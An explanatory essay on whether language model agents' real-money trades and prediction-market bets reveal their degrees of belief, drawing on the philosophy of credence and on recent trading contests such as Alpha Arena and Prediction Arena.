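# Real-money trading and betting by language model agents as evidence of what they believe

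## Degrees of belief, bets and market prices

A language model agent is a large language model with access to tools, so the text it produces can trigger actions such as searching the web, running code or buying something. Since late 2025, companies and researchers have given these agents real money to trade cryptocurrencies and shares and to bet on prediction markets, often with every order visible to the public. When a person bets on an election, onlookers infer something about how likely she thinks the result is. Whether a model's orders support the same kind of inference depends partly on how the agents' contracts pay out and partly on how betting relates to belief, which philosophers have debated for a century.

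### Credence and the fair price of a bet

Belief comes in degrees. Someone can be certain that Paris is the capital of France, fairly confident that a train will be on time and undecided about whether it will rain tomorrow. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainty that a claim is true and 0 means certainty that it is false.

The awkward part is saying where the number comes from, since nobody finds a 0.8 by looking inside a head. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws a comparison with mass. A chunk of iron has no little number written in it either; people assign the number by watching what the iron does on a balance. For credence, the classical balance is a bet. Take a bet that pays $1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For a person whose credence in rain is *x*, the expected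 payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by how likely she thinks it) is

*x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0 = $*x*.

If money is all she cares about, $*x* is the most she should pay for the bet and the least she should accept for selling it. The betting interpretation reverses this reasoning. If we offer her the bet at various prices and find the one at which she would as soon buy as sell, that price is her credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, state this for any stake. A bet is fair for an agent who would willingly take either side of it, and her credence is the fair price divided by the prize. Someone who regards $3 as the fair price of a bet that pays $5 has a credence of 0.6.

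The idea has two main sources. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", treated credences as revealed by an agent's preferences between options, at least under idealised conditions. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and identified credences with betting rates.

### The Dutch book

Ramsey also remarked, almost in passing, that a cunning bettor could take money from anyone whose credences broke the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.51 that it will rain and 0.51 that it won't. By the betting interpretation, she will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.02 and gets back $1, losing two cents whether or not it rains. If her credences were 0.45 and 0.45, the bookmaker would instead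 buy both bets from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar, so she avoids a sure loss only if her two credences add up to 1.

Gamblers call a set of bets a book, and a set that is certain to lose money is a Dutch book. A Dutch book can involve more than a claim and its negation. Schwarz gives the example of an agent with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. She will buy the separate bets on A and B for a total of 60 cents and sell the bet on "A or B" for 50. Since the two separate bets together pay out in the same circumstances as the combined bet, she is certain to lose ten cents. According to the Dutch book theorem, a Dutch book can be made against any set of betting rates that violates the probability axioms. Those axioms require that no probability is negative, that a logical truth has probability 1 and that the probabilities of incompatible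 claims add. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that nobody can make a Dutch book against rates that obey the axioms. De Finetti called credences that obey the axioms *coherent*.

Coherence is a weak requirement, since an agent with a credence of 0.99 in snow over the Sahara tomorrow and 0.01 in no snow is perfectly coherent. But a researcher can test for it without waiting to see what happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this with probabilities that language models gave for events built from stock returns. They used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against each set of forecasts, and took that profit as the measure of incoherence. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical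 connections. Irrelevant details in the context could raise it tenfold.

Philosophers disagree about whether a sure loss on paper shows that something is wrong with an agent's beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the objections at length. An incoherent agent may never meet a bookmaker, or may decline to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that a generous bettor could reverse every trade and hand the same agent a sure *gain*, which he calls a Czech book. Incoherence can also look reasonable. Someone who knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable, and has no idea which, might sensibly have a credence of one half, though the probability axioms require 1 or 0.

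A more modest claim survives these objections. An agent who values bets by their expected payoff, and whose credences are incoherent, will judge each of several bets fair even though they cannot all be fair. This is a defect in how the agent evaluates its options, but an incoherent trader can still make money for years if nobody offers it a combination of bets that guarantees a loss.

### An event contract and a perpetual future

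The philosophers' dollar bet is traded on prediction markets as an event contract, which pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on a central bank cutting interest rates at its next meeting trades at 60 cents. A buyer gains 40 cents if the bank cuts rates and loses 60 if it does not, ignoring fees. If her credence in a cut is 0.7, her expected profit is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 cents. This equals the gap between her credence and the price, which traders call the edge. With a credence of 0.6 she would expect to break even, and with 0.5 she would expect to lose 10 cents.

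An event contract pays $1 if the event happens, so people readily quote its price as a probability. For the same reason, a purchase seems to reveal what the buyer believes. If she wants only money and plans to hold the contract to the end, paying 60 cents implies a credence above 0.60, but it doesn't show how far above. Traders with credences of 0.61 and 0.95 would both buy, and an observer would have to look at how much they bought to tell them apart, perhaps using the Kelly fraction, a formula for the size of a bet. A buyer may also plan to sell early. She may think a rate cut is unlikely and still buy at 60 cents because she expects someone to pay 65 cents tomorrow.

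Much of the agents' crypto trading has used a different instrument, the perpetual future. This contract gains or loses with the price of an asset, has no expiry date and lets the trader take a position larger than her deposit. Suppose a trader deposits $100 and uses tenfold leverage to take a $1,000 long position in bitcoin, which profits if the price rises. She gains $50, half her deposit, if bitcoin rises by 5%, and loses the same amount if it falls by 5%. A fall of about 10% would use up the deposit, and the exchange will forcibly close the position somewhat before that. Every few hours, traders on one side of the market also make a small payment to those on the other, which keeps the contract's price close to bitcoin's.

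This trade is much harder to turn into a credence because no single event settles it. If the trader gives a credence of 0.4 to a rise of 10% and 0.6 to a fall of 5%, her expected profit on the $1,000 position is 0.4 × $100 − 0.6 × $50 = $10, so she goes long even though she thinks bitcoin will probably fall. The position reflects an average over all the price moves she considers possible, and many different sets of credences have the same average.

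### Why not simply ask

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three usual ways of assigning credences, or degrees of belief, to language models. The first, which researchers have long used, is to ask the model how likely something is, such as a rate cut. The second is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. The third is to look at the probability the model assigns to the next word, for instance to "True" after a statement followed by "True or False?". Keeling and Street think it is at least plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They are more worried that, even if models have credences, these methods may not track them.

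When asked directly how likely an event is, a model could give a number that doesn't reflect a belief. The number may change each time the model is asked, because the model chooses its words partly at random. It has also learned from writing in which careful people say "about 70%", so it could be repeating the phrase. It could even be well calibrated by imitating people who are. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the things it calls 80% likely turn out true. The model also loses no money if it says 70% and the event doesn't happen.

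Economists commonly test whether people mean what they say by looking for an action that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. *StakeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models interpret the comments of prediction-market traders, takes this idea from Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which people reveal private information by choosing a costly action. In *StakeBench*, that action is holding a position. A trader who privately puts an event at 50% can announce 90% for free, but if she buys the contract at 80 cents, she loses an expected 30 cents. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study of betting with play money, gives a simpler reason for using stakes, which is that they express a model's confidence as a number, while a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but" leaves it unclear.

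Stating betting odds is different from placing a bet, though. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked three models to state fair betting odds on their own answers to questions about causes. Given a short version of the request, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1, the odds of a coin toss, 81% of the time, and the paper concluded that it had probably misunderstood what betting odds are. The other two models' odds had no significant relation to either their accuracy or the confidence scores they reported. All three models are far weaker than the ones now trading, but the result is a reason not to assume that an answer measures belief better just because it is phrased as betting odds.

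### Belief mixed with desire

The main philosophical objection to this approach is that people's actions depend on their preferences as well as their beliefs. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek make this objection in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), where they argue against defining credences by bets or by preferences more generally. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences, so his response to any bet would carry no information about what he believes.

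The problem also arises, in a milder form, for ordinary bettors. Schwarz uses Daniel Bernoulli's proposal that the value of money to a person grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. Suppose such a person owns exactly $1 and has a credence of one half in rain. A bet that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if it rains has an expected profit of ten cents, but she turns it down because losing 40 cents would hurt her slightly more than gaining 60 cents would please her. The most she will pay is about 38 cents, so an observer who applied the betting interpretation would report a credence of 0.38, well below her actual credence of 0.5. If she starts with $1,000 instead, the error almost disappears, because she will pay up to about 49.99 cents for the same bet.

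Small stakes therefore help, and de Finetti recommended them. But Ramsey had already noticed that people can't always be bothered with trifles, so stakes can also be too small.

Offering a bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. As Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue, whether an agent accepts a bet depends on the credence she would have after being offered it, which may differ from the credence she has now. This is common in markets, where someone's eagerness to sell a contract at 60 cents is some evidence that it is worth less.

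Functionalists such as the philosopher David Lewis accept that bets never isolate belief, but deny that this is fatal. On their view, a credence just is a state that responds to evidence and, together with desires, guides choice. An observer has to find the combination of credences and desires that makes best sense of everything the agent does. Ramsey had shown how one might begin. Suppose a woman does not care how a coin lands, and is indifferent between a gamble that pays $100 if heads and nothing if tails, and the reverse gamble. Her credence in heads must then be one half, however she values money. If she values either gamble the same as $40 in hand, then $40 is halfway in value, for her, between nothing and $100. If she also values a $100 bet on rain the same as $40, her credence in rain is 0.5, although the cash price alone would suggest 0.4.

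The method is elegant, but it requires many choices by one agent whose tastes and opinions do not change between them, and the choices must be consistent enough for some set of credences and desires to fit them. Eriksson and Hájek are unpersuaded by it and prefer to treat credence as a basic concept that cannot be defined by behaviour. Keeling and Street note that it is not obvious that a language model has mental states at all, or does anything that such states could explain. This may not matter on the behaviourist view common in microeconomics, where credences are only numbers that an observer derives from a pattern of choices and do not describe anything beyond that pattern.

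The remaining shortcut is to assume what the bettor wants. The philosopher David Christensen reasons about "simple agents", who want only money and value every dollar equally, because their bets would track their credences closely. A model instructed to maximise profit resembles a simple agent but may not be one, since its training may have left it cautious or inclined to trade often, and its instructions may also require it to protect its capital. An order to buy at 60 cents could then come from a credence of 0.7, a taste for risk, or a rule in the software. An observer of the trading records therefore has to work out which credences, if any, can be inferred from a model's trades.

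## The live experiments and what they recorded

To infer a model's credence from an order, an observer needs a record of what information the model had and which other orders it could have placed. It also helps if the model wrote down a probability before it traded, and if a later event showed whether the bet was right. The main contests collected only part of this, because their organisers mostly wanted to know how well models trade.

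### Six models trading crypto

In October 2025, the American start-up Nof1 began Alpha Arena, a public trading contest between language models. It described the design in a blog post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, during the first season. The company gave $10,000 each to two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1, and four American ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, ether and Dogecoin, on the Hyperliquid exchange, and no human could intervene. Their only goal was to maximise net profit across open and closed positions.

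These agents were very simple and could not search the web, run code or read the news. Every two or three minutes, a program sent the model a text prompt with recent prices and trading volumes, some technical indicators (standard formulas that summarise how a price has been moving) and the state of its account. The model replied with an action, which the program passed to the exchange. Engineers call everything around the model, from the prompt to the order rules, the harness. Alpha Arena's harness gave the model no history of its past decisions, apart from its open positions and the plans attached to them.

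In Alpha Arena, the model could open a long position, open a short position (which profits if the price falls), hold or close. Sina's overview, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), puts the limit on leverage at twentyfold. Once a position was open, the model could not add to it or trim it, so it could not sell a little if its credence in a rise fell slightly. A long run of "hold" replies is therefore compatible with a changing credence.

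For each order, the model had to give the coin, direction, quantity and leverage, along with a justification, a price at which to take profits, a price at which to cut losses, a condition that would void the plan, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The blog post describes one trade from start to finish. On the morning of 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth about $10,260 and bought 0.62 bitcoin at roughly $108,000 each with twentyfold leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times its account. The model planned to take profits at $111,000 and cut losses at $106,361, gave rising momentum as its reason, and reported a confidence of 0.72. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the harness called the model 443 times, and each time it chose to hold. Then bitcoin reached the target and the position closed automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

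Few human traders leave such a detailed record, but the form didn't specify which event the 0.72 referred to. It could be the chance that bitcoin would reach $111,000 before falling to $106,361, the chance that the trade would make any money, or a general rating of how good the trade looked. Nof1 had also revised the prompt before launch, after early test versions traded so often that fees dominated their results. The revised prompt encouraged fewer, larger positions and tied their size to the confidence score, so a match between confidence and size may show only that the model followed instructions.

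The season ended on 3 November, after 17 days. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October. They then lost most of those gains, but were the only models to finish ahead, with profits of $2,232 and $489. Claude lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and GPT-5 $6,267. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. All six models made money on 25 to 30% of their trades, including the two that finished in profit, which can happen when the gains on winning trades are much larger than the losses on the others.

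Published final balances for GPT-5 conflict, though it came last by either figure. The loss reported by Protos implies a balance of $3,733, and Sina reports nearly the same percentage loss. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives $4,126, from results shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The two sets of figures agree to within a dollar on Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek but differ by about $390 to $1,260 on the other four models, with ForkLog higher for GPT-5 and Gemini and lower for Claude and Grok. Nof1's blog post has no final balances because it came out before the season ended. The lower figure for GPT-5 is probably the final one, since ForkLog also reports that the contest's own website showed worse results than the founder's list. He may have drawn up the list while some positions were still open.

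During the contest, Nof1's website showed the market data sent to each model, along with the model's reasoning and orders. Outsiders could check the trades against Hyperliquid's public records. The main omission was the system prompt, the standing instructions given to every model, which Nof1 had not released when it published the post.

### Eight models and four prompts

In its next season, Season 1.5, Nof1 moved from crypto to contracts tied to American technology shares. The models traded on a platform called trade.xyz, using contracts that track the share prices of Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Palantir, as well as the Nasdaq index, but give the holder no shares. As in the first season, there was no event to settle a bet.

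According to Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, the official season ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, after a test period, and trading continued until 12 December. The field had grown to eight models: Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max. They now received news, measures of market sentiment and company data as well as prices.

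The main change was that every model traded in four separate $10,000 accounts, each with different instructions, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. One account used a new baseline prompt. In "monk mode", the prompt stressed preserving capital and discouraged frequent trading. A third version showed the model how its rivals were doing and, according to Lu, made finishing first the goal. The fourth was a high-leverage mode, which Sina and Lu describe differently. Sina says that it lifted the limit on leverage, while Lu says that it forced every trade to use twentyfold leverage on the Nasdaq contract and tenfold on the rest. The difference matters because a model's choice of leverage can indicate its confidence or appetite for risk, and a fixed multiple removes part of that choice.

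Running one model under several prompts is useful for studying belief. If the model buys Nvidia under one prompt but does not buy it under another, at the same moment and with the same data, the instructions may have caused the difference. The version with the rankings is the hardest to interpret. A contestant who cares only about coming first has good reason to take long shots once she falls behind, so her bets may reflect her rank more than her credences.

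Only six of the 32 accounts finished in profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 34.59% in the version with the rankings and 12.11% across its four accounts, according to Sina. Grok placed 158 trades in that version, while Qwen placed 1,418 with the same prompt. Prompts could also change a single model's result. By Lu's figures, DeepSeek lost about $5,050 with the baseline prompt and made $730 in monk mode. A press release from SUI Group, which invested in Nof1 in 2026, attributes the 32 results to both seasons together, but eight models with four prompts each account for all 32.

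Sina says the prompts, reasoning and orders from season 1.5 are fully archived and public. It reported on 27 November 2026 that season 2 had not begun. Nof1 plans to use season 2 mainly to test its own models, with web search and more time to reason, so the results may not be directly comparable with those from earlier seasons.

### Prediction Arena

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade event contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and an early version of Grok 4.20. They traded for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026.

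Each model could act every 15 to 45 minutes. At the start of each cycle it received current prices, the rules for deciding each contract, its cash and open positions, its recent gains and losses, and a summary of patterns in its winning and losing trades. It could then search the web, write notes for later cycles and trade. All six models chose from the same 29 series of markets, on topics including inflation, the Oscars and the weather. They could not borrow, and the harness stopped them from putting more than 15% of their account into any one market.

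The prompt suggested that, for each trade, the model research the event, calculate its true probability, check which side of the contract would win in which circumstances, work out the expected profit after fees and only then decide how much to buy. This is close to how a trader reasons under the betting interpretation. But the final order consisted of a decision to buy or sell, with optional reasoning. It had no field for the probability, so anyone who wants that number has to look in the model's written reasoning, where it may not appear. Zhang and colleagues saved the full reasoning, searches and notes from every cycle, but left an analysis of calibration for future work.

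The contest produced 2,916 trades on Kalshi and 700 settled positions. A contract settles when it pays out after the outcome is known. One reason for the gap is that the models often sold early, exiting between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome, depending on the model. The prompt had told them they could make money by betting on the outcome and waiting for settlement, or by trading on price movements and selling beforehand. Because of these early exits, readers can't assume that a purchase was a bet on the outcome. The exits don't prove that the models were trading on price movements, since a model can also sell after changing its mind.

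The trades are also an incomplete record of what the models would have traded. Orders had to execute immediately, and they often failed because nobody was offering contracts at the order's price. A model also could not leave an order waiting in the market at a price it chose, which would have given a clearer indication of its estimate of the contract's value.

Every model lost money:

| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return | Settled positions that made money |
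|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% |

The last column does not measure accuracy. If the market is right, someone who buys contracts at 20 cents should expect to win about one time in five, and she makes money if she wins one time in three. GLM-4.7 lost the least money although fewer than a third of its settled positions were profitable.

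The ranking also changed during the contest. On 14 February the early Grok 4.20 was in the lead despite being down 4.4%. It had been up 15.5% eight days earlier, but on 11 February it lost 9% of its account in a few hours when several related positions settled against it together.

Weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the Kalshi contest was largely a test of weather forecasting. This has some advantages for studying belief, because weather contracts settle often and leave little room for argument about the outcome. But these results are weak evidence of how the same models would bet on an election or a central bank's decision.

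The researchers ran two smaller trials alongside the main one. From 9 February the six models also traded real money on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they searched for markets themselves and lost only 1.1% on average. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, began paper trading on 6 March, using live market prices and simulated money. GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on Kalshi from five trades, and Gemini 3.1 Pro placed no trades there. The simulated orders always went through, even if no real trader would have taken the other side. The paper trading also covered only three days, which is too short to rank the models.

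### Thousands of vaults with one model

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment, DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days on Base, a blockchain in the Ethereum network. Users put ether, Ethereum's currency, into 3,505 vaults, which are programs on the blockchain that hold money and restrict what anyone can do with it. Each vault had an agent that traded its contents, and every agent ran on the same version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

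The agents could trade only 12 memecoins, tokens whose value rests mostly on their popularity. The harness called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour with the latest prices, the vault's holdings, a record of recent actions and its owner's instructions. Each time, the model had to choose exactly one action, either buy, sell or observe, which meant doing nothing. Software then rejected any trade that broke the rules, such as one larger than the owner's maximum. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that bought a token had to sell it at a price nearly 5% higher to break even.

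Owners could not choose individual trades, but they could strongly influence them by setting five sliders, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification, and by writing strategies in ordinary language. If two agents see the same market and one buys ten times as much of a token as the other, it is probably because their owners asked for different things or their vaults held different assets, since the model is the same. The 3,505 vaults therefore should not be counted as 3,505 separate opinions. They are more useful for studying how one model turns instructions into trades, especially since Barton and colleagues kept the model's version, settings and prompt template fixed throughout the event.

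By the end, the system had called the model 7.5 million times and carried out roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or about one for every 25 calls. The agents deployed more than 5,000 ether and generated about $20 million in trading volume. The longest-running agents each went through more than 6,000 cycles. The main result is that 99.9% of the valid transactions the system submitted went through, which is a measure of reliability, not profit.

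For every call, the researchers logged the owner's instructions, the full prompt, the model's reasoning and reply, the result of the checks, the vault's holdings and what happened on the blockchain. They list no probability. A probability would have to refer to an event, and a memecoin doesn't define one. The public can query the blockchain records through an online dashboard, but the paper's measurements also draw on internal logs.

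### Market bots and other arenas

Bots were betting on prediction markets before any of these contests began. Olas, a project that builds autonomous programs with their own blockchain accounts, has supported trading bots since 2023 on Omen, a small prediction market that runs on the Gnosis blockchain. A typical bot sends a market's question to a separate prediction service, which queries a language model and returns a probability. Ordinary code compares that probability with the market price, decides whether to bet and calculates the amount. Each bet therefore pairs a probability with a real order on a definite event, but the order is no further evidence of what the model believes, because the code derives it from the probability by a fixed rule. The bots' results can show whether acting on a model's forecasts makes money, but not whether the model itself would act on them.

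Consumer products have also begun to appear, such as the agents that the American brokerage Public offers for trading Kalshi contracts. These agents trade in customers' private accounts, so outsiders learn little from them.

There are many smaller contests. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 market-related arenas for AI models. According to ThinkAdvisor, at least one model made money in every arena, but the median model was profitable in only two. Moran considers most of the experiments too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. Many were created by individuals or start-ups that hope to use them to launch another product, and Nof1 wants to sell a system for building trading agents.

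HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* covers six weeks of live trading by somewhat newer models. Kimi K2.5 earned the best return and managed its risk more carefully than Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which used high leverage and had larger falls. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, which limited both its gains and its losses. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The losses in this section are therefore poor evidence of how well a current model would trade, though the problems of inferring a belief from an order do not depend on the model's skill.

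The main deployments compare as follows.

| Deployment | Real money? | Probability recorded beside the order? | Public data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Yes | A confidence score from 0 to 1, with no stated event | Trades, market data sent to the models, reasoning and orders |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Yes | Published accounts mention none | Prompts, reasoning and orders |
| Prediction Arena, six original models | Yes | No separate field, though the reasoning may contain one | Summary results |
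| Prediction Arena, four newer models | No | No separate field, though the reasoning may contain one | Summary results |
| DX Terminal Pro vaults on Base | Yes | None among the logged fields | Blockchain records |
| Olas bots on Omen | Yes | Yes, from a separate prediction service | Bets on the blockchain |

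## Whether real money matters to a language model

Nof1 argued that paper trading leaves out much of the difficulty and accountability of a real market, so it ran Alpha Arena with real capital. But "real money" can mean that the account's owner can lose it, that the operator has told the model so, or that the model trades differently as a result, and any one of these can be true without the others.

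In Alpha Arena, Nof1 itself stood to lose $60,000. In the parts of the prompt it published, Nof1 did not tell the models whether the dollars were real, though it may have done so in the unpublished system prompt. A researcher can also promise a model money that nobody intends to pay, and a model may doubt a true promise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional, handcrafted tests. Signs that the model had noticed a test were much more common in the traditional tests than in either kind of conversation. If a model takes a trading account for another test, telling it truthfully that the money is real may have no effect.

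Real money can affect a language model's choices only by changing the text the model receives. Suppose a model gets exactly the same prompt for two accounts, one holding $10,000 and the other empty. Any difference between its two replies comes from the randomness in how it picks words. Real money can change the text if the prompt mentions it, or if trading in a real market leads to different prompts later, for instance because an order failed.

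### Why stakes should reveal belief

The case for real stakes comes from human bettors and has four premises:

1. By her own reckoning, a bettor does best on average if her bets match her credences.
2. She believes that she will really win or lose the money.
3. She values the money.
4. Because she values it, she thinks about the question and bets on what she believes, even if another answer would be easier or more flattering.

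If all of this holds, her bet is better evidence of her credence than a remark that costs her nothing.

An event contract still rewards accurate credences when the bettor is a language model, and a convincing prompt may lead the model to expect a real payout. But the model may not value that payout. If it loses $500 of its operator's money, it goes on answering prompts as before, whereas a person who lost that much of their own money would have less for rent.

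### Play money among people

Even for people, money may matter less than the argument suggests. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls that the economist Justin Wolfers bet him a bottle of wine in 2003 that real-money prediction markets would be more accurate than play-money ones. To settle the bet, they compared NewsFutures, the play-money market Servan-Schreiber ran at the time, with TradeSports, an Irish real-money exchange, over 208 American football games.

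Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, used each market's last price before noon on game day as its forecast. The average error, which they defined as the probability given to the losing team, was 0.439 on the real-money market TradeSports and 0.436 on the play-money market NewsFutures, a difference easily explained by chance. In a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks.

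This is good evidence about market prices but weaker evidence about individual traders. As Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point out, real money probably gives people more reason to do research, but it also lets a rich trader move the price whether or not she knows anything. On NewsFutures, traders could get rich in play money only by being right. These two effects may have cancelled out. Football was also a favourable case for play money, because journalists and bookmakers had already done much of the research. The play money also had some value, since the richest players could use it to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

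Servan-Schreiber has since collected more evidence from Hypermind, a play-money market he launched in 2014 with $5,000 a year in prizes. He compared its daily probabilities with those of two real-money markets for four political upsets of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Emmanuel Macron's election. On average, Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair. Four events are very few, and he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the result agrees with the football study. It also agrees with *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), an experiment that found no significant difference between real and hypothetical rewards when people chose between earlier and later payments.

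Servan-Schreiber and colleagues conclude that markets need knowledgeable, motivated traders, and that money is only one way to motivate them. Their play-money traders wanted prizes or bragging rights. A language model would need a substitute for these.

### Whether a model values the payoff

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. One version of the prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no payment. The models got 68.6% of answers right with the bonus and 68.1% without it, and the small differences for individual models showed no pattern.

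Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model has no effort to hold back, because it always runs the same computation. That is too strong as a general claim, because models can do better work when a prompt asks for it, at least on writing tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. Adding a plea for good work to the prompt improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, as judged by a panel of AIs that did not know which version they were reading.

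Offering a reward did not improve the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and built a ranking from its choices. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won a competition. The judges preferred the piece written for a high-ranked outcome over the one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

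These results count against the idea that a model will think harder about an event because money depends on it. They count less against the idea that it will choose the better-paying bet, because placing a bet is a choice, and in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment the models' preferences predicted their choices but did not affect their effort.

### An instruction to maximise profit

A defender of the trading contests can reply that the model doesn't need to want money, because its operator tells it to make some, as happened in both Alpha Arena and Prediction Arena. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira concluded from simulated stock markets that models don't care about money unless instructed to, and that they follow their instructions even when this loses them money. On the functionalist view of belief and desire, a goal that steers a model's choices may be enough of a desire for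 the betting argument to work.

There is some evidence that a model's bets carry information about its confidence even when no real money is at stake. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, three models predicted whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and bet up to 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction. Their instructions were to maximise their final balance. They were right on 168 of their 170 largest bets (99%), compared with 74% of their smallest. Their overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

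But this reply justifies only the use of bets, not the use of real money. If the model gets its goal from the instruction, the same instruction should work with simulated dollars.

It also leaves open how well a model converts the goal into choices. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and declining to answer earns nothing. A model that wants points should answer only if its credence is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models questions with penalties of this kind and found that they answered almost everything, even when the penalties were so high that they should mostly have declined. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B declined more often when its confidence was low, and also when the researchers instructed it to use a higher threshold.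 The two studies used different models and questions, but their results are compatible. A model may be able to apply a threshold that someone gives it and still fail to work out the right threshold from the payoffs, which a trading model has to do.

"Maximise profit" also doesn't specify how much risk to take. If a model reads it as an order to maximise expected profit, it should prefer a 50% chance of $210 to a certain $100. But a model could instead treat losses as worse than equal gains. Nof1 complicated the goal further by showing each model its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, to discourage reckless trading.

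### Changing what the model hears about the stakes

If real money matters to a model through its prompt, researchers can test this by changing the prompt. The closest published experiment comes from Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between a fixed number of tokens and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They raised the fixed amount step by step to find where each model stopped choosing the gamble. At first the tokens were worth nothing. In later versions, they told the models that the final number of tokens would decide how much computing hardware an AI system received, how strongly its future answers would lean towards helpfulness, or how much money a person received, at ten dollars a token.

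Of the nine models, all except GPT-5.6 responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards the safe option. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious when a person's money depended on the tokens but did not respond to consequences for AI systems. Claude Opus 5 responded to consequences for AI systems but not to a person's money, although it was already cautious on a person's behalf before any money was involved.

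This matters for the betting argument because the prompt had fixed the odds at fifty-fifty. Suppose a model values an even chance of 20 tokens at 10 tokens when the prompt states no consequences, and at 8 when it states one. The betting interpretation then gives a credence of 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, although the prompt stated a probability of 0.5 and the model has no reason to doubt it. Higher stakes would have made the bet worse evidence of the model's credence, because they would have made the model more cautious without changing its belief.

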